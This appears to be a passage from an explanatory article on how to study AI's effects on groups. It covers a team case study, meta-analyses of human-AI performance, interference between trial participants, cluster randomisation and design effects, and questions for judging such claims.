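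All three teams said the AI produced material faster than they could absorb it. Members worked in private sessions and then struggled to combine the results. One team received a summary that Claude had drafted for a member, but the others could not follow its unexplained acronyms. Another team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work," one participant wrote. When the researchers asked what they would change, the teams wanted to share their sessions and work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

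The observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Sankaran and Banerjee point out that the teams may still have checked those results, because people may have decided privately or the observers may have been too busy to write everything down.

Nobody scored the quality of the teams' papers or of the complete draft that an AI system produced without human help during the same session, although the study's full title adds that "the AI worked" and "the research didn't". No team worked without AI, and four people with 100 minutes to write a paper would probably struggle with any tools. The participants all came from one organisation and already knew the assistants well.

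This case shows that skilled people with good AI assistants do not always share what they learn from them, and it suggests possible reasons. A single case cannot show how often this happens or whether AI was the cause. Sankaran and Banerjee therefore use their explanation to predict the result of a controlled experiment: teams with private assistants and a tight deadline will jointly check a smaller share of the AI's output than teams whose assistants share a common context, or teams with private assistants and more time.

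## What studies of individuals can and cannot show

The experiment that Sankaran and Banerjee propose would need dozens of teams, and each team would yield only one result. Testing one person with one chatbot is much easier. Researchers have now run enough experiments on individuals using AI to pool the results, but those results apply to groups only under certain conditions.

### The pooled evidence

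Vaccaro and colleagues maintain a meta-analysis that AI agents extend as new papers appear. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all about generative AI. An earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 effect sizes from 74 papers, mostly about older kinds of AI. Both report effect sizes as *g*, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

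| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Both analyses found augmentation without synergy, although they share almost no studies.

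The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that people and AI are getting worse at working together. The two intervals overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the newer figure to −0.20. The newer figure also comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not test AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those 54 may differ from the rest. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that can arise when unsuccessful experiments go unpublished.

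Neither analysis shows much about groups. The update accepts experiments in which "a human and a generative AI system" work together, but it doesn't report how many had several people per group. In the supplement to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the researchers explain that they chose individual people as their main unit of analysis, and they did not compare results by group size. The pool may include some group experiments, but the average can't show whether their results were different. It therefore doesn't show whether groups gain as much from AI as individuals do, or what happens to people whose colleagues use it.

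Reviews that count the people in each team suggest that groups of people are a minority. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examined 53 papers with experiments on "human-AI teams". In 34 of them, the team was one person and one AI system. The next most common arrangement, two people with one AI system, appeared in seven. No team had several people and several AI systems.

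The word "team" is therefore a poor guide to what researchers tested. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full and classed 27 as studies of one person with one AI system. Of these, 14 still described their outcomes with terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination". In one, endoscopists used AI to help them judge videos of lesions. Another paper studied physicians and nurses working with an AI agent in simulated intensive care teams of four. Only the second study could show whether a nurse speaks up when a physician is wrong. Shi and colleagues chose the papers for variety, so these proportions do not describe the whole field.

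Sorting papers by their titles and abstracts would not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues classed 23 papers as studies of several people working as peers, but two language models given only the titles and any available abstracts and search notes classified just 11 to 13 of them that way. Even with the full text, pairs of human coders agreed on the type of arrangement in only 16 of 31 comparisons before a lead researcher settled the differences.

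### When one person's AI affects another's result

A trial with thousands of individuals can still mislead about what will happen when everybody has AI, because the usual comparison assumes that giving AI to one participant does not change anyone else's result. Statisticians call such effects on other participants interference.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 training places, and a researcher gives an AI writing assistant to a randomly chosen half of them. Fifteen of the 50 applicants with the assistant (30%) get a place, as do five of the 50 without it (10%), so the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. If all 100 applicants had the assistant, there would still be only 20 places, so the success rate would be 20%, the same as if nobody had it.

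Compared with a round without any AI, users gained 10 points and non-users lost 10. The trial combines the two:

trial's estimate = effect on users − effect on non-users

Here that is 10 − (−10), or 20. The figure can help an applicant decide whether to use the assistant while half the others do, but a government can't use it to work out how many more people would get a place if it bought the assistant for everyone. Better applications might still help the organisers choose better people, but the researcher would have to measure that separately.

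Limits on people's time can have the same effect as a limit on places. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes work by Boutilier and others on services provided by staff with limited capacity. The size of the measured effect depends partly on how many staff the researchers recruit and how they assign participants. For example, when a programmer gets AI in a small trial, colleagues may review the extra code the same day, but the same code may wait for a week if the whole company gets AI.

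Interference can also hide a benefit. Suppose support workers each solve 10 problems a day. Half of them get an assistant and now solve 14. They pass on some of what they learn, so their colleagues without the assistant solve 12. The trial compares 14 with 12 and estimates a gain of two problems a day per worker. If everyone had the assistant and solved 14, the gain would be four, twice the estimate.

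*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a check for this problem in a healthcare experiment in which some patients consulted a chatbot before seeing a physician. Physicians who had met such patients did not treat their other patients differently. But if those physicians had passed on what they learned to colleagues in the comparison group, both groups would have changed and the comparison would not have shown the change. The researchers considered this possibility and thought it unlikely to alter their conclusions.

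In science, such effects could easily pass between co-authors. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares social and behavioural scientists who write with AI to similar scientists who do not. When the researchers removed scientists from the comparison group who had already worked with a future AI user, they estimated that AI raised productivity by 81% in 2025. When they removed everyone who had worked with an AI user at any time, the estimate was 88%. We would expect a higher estimate if AI users had helped their co-authors a little, but the stricter rule also changes who is left in the comparison, so the difference could have another cause.

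### Testing whole groups

The most direct remedy is to randomise whole groups. If Ruth has an AI assistant and Tomas does not, Tomas will still hear some of its answers in their meeting, so comparing the two would miss part of its effect. Comparing teams where everyone has the assistant with teams where nobody does would include the effect of what members pass on to each other.

This works only if the groups do not affect one another. Dividing the 100 applicants into teams of five and giving AI to half the teams would not solve the problem, because all the teams would still compete for the same 20 places. The researcher would need to run many separate competitions, giving AI to everyone in some and to nobody in the others. Forty competitions of 100 people each would involve 4,000 applicants but provide only 40 independent comparisons.

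Córdova and colleagues randomised whole groups in their hiring experiment, which had 414 participants in 138 groups of three. These are not 414 independent observations, because people who have just talked to one another tend to give similar answers. Three people who sat through the same dull meeting will probably all rate it poorly. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

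Here *m* is the number of people per group. ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike members of a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers from different groups and 1 if they always give the same answer. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide as much information. For 414 people in groups of three:

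| ICC | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 414 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 345 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 296 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 207 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 138 |

The last row applies to the main outcome, whether all three members voted for the best candidate, because each group has only one result. Córdova and colleagues correctly counted each group once, so their estimate of the gain ranges from about 4 to 44 percentage points. Counting each member as a separate result would have narrowed the range to about 13 to 35 and made the estimate look far more certain than it is. For the questionnaires, where members could give different answers, the researchers adjusted their standard errors for similarity within groups.

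The ICC depends on what researchers measure. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values lie between 0 and 0.2. A small ICC can still matter in large groups. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of groups of 20 with an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the study needs almost twice as many people as one that randomises individuals.

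In the experiment at Gap Inc., Farach and colleagues measured an intraclass correlation of 0.14 for the documents that employees wrote alone after working in pairs. The design effect was only 1.05, partly because many pairs contributed just one document. The 210 documents therefore gave about as much statistical information as 200 independent ones.

Adding groups usually helps a study more than enlarging them. With an ICC of 0.1, doubling the number of groups from 138 to 276 would raise the equivalent number of independent people from 345 to 690. Doubling the size of each group from three to six would require the same number of participants but raise the equivalent number only to 552. At the extreme, a study that runs one network once has a single observation of how such a network behaves, even if the network includes hundreds of people.

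Group experiments therefore need more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 33% to 43%, researchers would need about 730 people if each worked alone, but about 730 groups, or 2,200 people, if they worked in groups of three. Dropouts increase the number needed, because one person leaving can spoil the whole group's result. If each person independently has an 8% chance of leaving, 22% of groups of three will lose somebody. Córdova and colleagues lost 23% of their groups because somebody did not vote.

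### Finding out where a gain comes from

Comparing groups where everyone has AI with groups where nobody does shows AI's total effect on a group, but not how much of that effect reaches people who don't use it. To measure that, researchers can randomly decide what share of each group will have AI, and then randomly choose which members get it.

In the competition for training places, applicants with the assistant were three times as likely to succeed as those without it. If that ratio stayed the same, varying the share of users would give these results:

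| Applicants with AI, out of 100 | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | – |
| 10 | 50% | 17% | 33 |
| 50 | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| 90 | 21% | 7% | 14 |
| 100 | 20% | – | – |

The overall success rate is 20% in every row. Early users gain a great deal, late users gain little, and people who never use the assistant lose more as others take it up. Trials with 10 and 90 users would produce very different estimates of the same software's benefit, and both estimates would be accurate for their own participants. Varying the share of users leaves fewer groups in each condition. If Córdova and colleagues had divided their 138 groups among four shares of users, they would have had only 34 or 35 groups for each.

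Researchers can add extra comparison groups to answer other questions. A nominal group with the same AI requires more participants, and the researchers must choose a rule for combining their work. Testing AI alone requires no participants, although people may still have to score the results. Surprisingly few experiments in the updated meta-analysis included this test, even though it takes so little effort.

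Researchers also need to record how similar people's errors and ideas are, because a crowd's error depends on how much its members disagree as well as how accurate each of them is. To compare errors, researchers need each person's responses to many questions with known answers, collected before the group talks. With only 30 questions, the estimated correlation between two people's errors has a margin of error of about ±0.36, which is too wide to tell a harmless correlation from a serious one. Averaging over many pairs of people narrows the margin. But asking for answers in advance may change the discussion, because people may feel bound to defend an opinion they have written down.

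The evidence is also limited by how briefly participants used the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

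Only ten of the papers had conditions in which participants were told the right answers. Without this feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.17 standard deviations, and with it they did better by 0.12. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Still, the pooled shortfall may be partly due to participants' inexperience.

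A group has even more to learn, such as which member writes good prompts and whose corrections to trust. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to follow people and machines over several rounds or longer periods, because each can change how the other behaves. Such studies take money and patience, and group members may leave before the study ends. A company could also replace its model halfway through a year-long study, and the researchers would then have to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the new model.

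### What individual studies do well

Given these costs, it makes sense to study individuals first. Such studies are better suited to finding out why a combination of people and AI succeeds or fails, because nobody else's behaviour complicates the result.

One example in the 2024 meta-analysis is a set of experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same design for several tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and the AI was right 73% of the time. Together they reached 69%, worse than the AI alone. When people classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%.

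Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. The wider pool of experiments fits this idea. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better. This is a correlation across experiments, but group researchers could test whether a team does better when its most knowledgeable member, rather than its most confident one, decides when to overrule the chatbot.

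Individual results can also predict group results when the work is separable. Hughes and Habli use a classification that helps identify such cases. In pooled work, members contribute without interacting. In sequential work, one member has to finish before another can start. In reciprocal work, members interact two at a time, and in intensive work, everyone interacts at once.

AI's effect on a group is easiest to predict for pooled work, where members work separately and their output is added together. If five volunteers phone donors from separate lists, and AI lets each make 24 calls in an evening instead of 20, the team will make 120 calls instead of 100. Donations may not rise as much if the calls compete for the same money.

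When work is done in sequence, researchers also need to know which step is slowest. If Ruth drafts 10 letters an hour and Tomas can check 12, the charity can send 10. If AI lets Ruth draft 15, the charity can send only 12, because Tomas can't check any more than that. A 50% increase in drafts therefore produces only a 20% increase in letters sent.

For reciprocal and intensive work, individual scores may predict group performance poorly, because conversation can change what people contribute. At Procter & Gamble, for instance, AI seemed to help people working alone more than it helped pairs.

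Even when people work separately, predicting a group's accuracy requires knowing whether its members' errors are independent. Suppose Ruth, Tomas and Iman each look for a mistake in a grant application, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose they all use the same AI assistant, which cuts each person's chance of missing the mistake to 10%. If their errors were still independent, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time. But if each of them misses it exactly when the assistant does, all three will miss it 10% of the time. In that case, the assistant halves each person's chance of missing the mistake but makes the group more than 12 times as likely to miss it.

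A study of individuals could have revealed this danger without any meeting if the researchers had recorded which mistakes each person missed, not just how many. Individual data are very useful for designing groups whose members don't need to talk. *Beyond AI advice* used existing individual judgements to work out how well a person, an AI and a tiebreaker would do together. Berger and colleagues point out that synergy is well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements, though people who take advice from AI often fail to achieve it.

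### Questions to ask about a claim

These questions help to judge any claim about what AI does to groups:

- How many people were in each group, and did the researchers randomise and count groups or individuals?
- Who could see the AI's output? Only 20 of the 86 papers that Shi and colleagues read made this clear.
- Did the researchers compare the group with the same kind of group without AI, with people working separately with the same AI, and with the AI alone?
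- Could one person's use of AI have helped or harmed somebody in the comparison group?
- Would the benefit remain if everyone had AI, or does it depend on others not having it?
- Did anyone check whether members' errors or ideas became more alike?
- Did people have enough time and feedback to learn when the AI was wrong?
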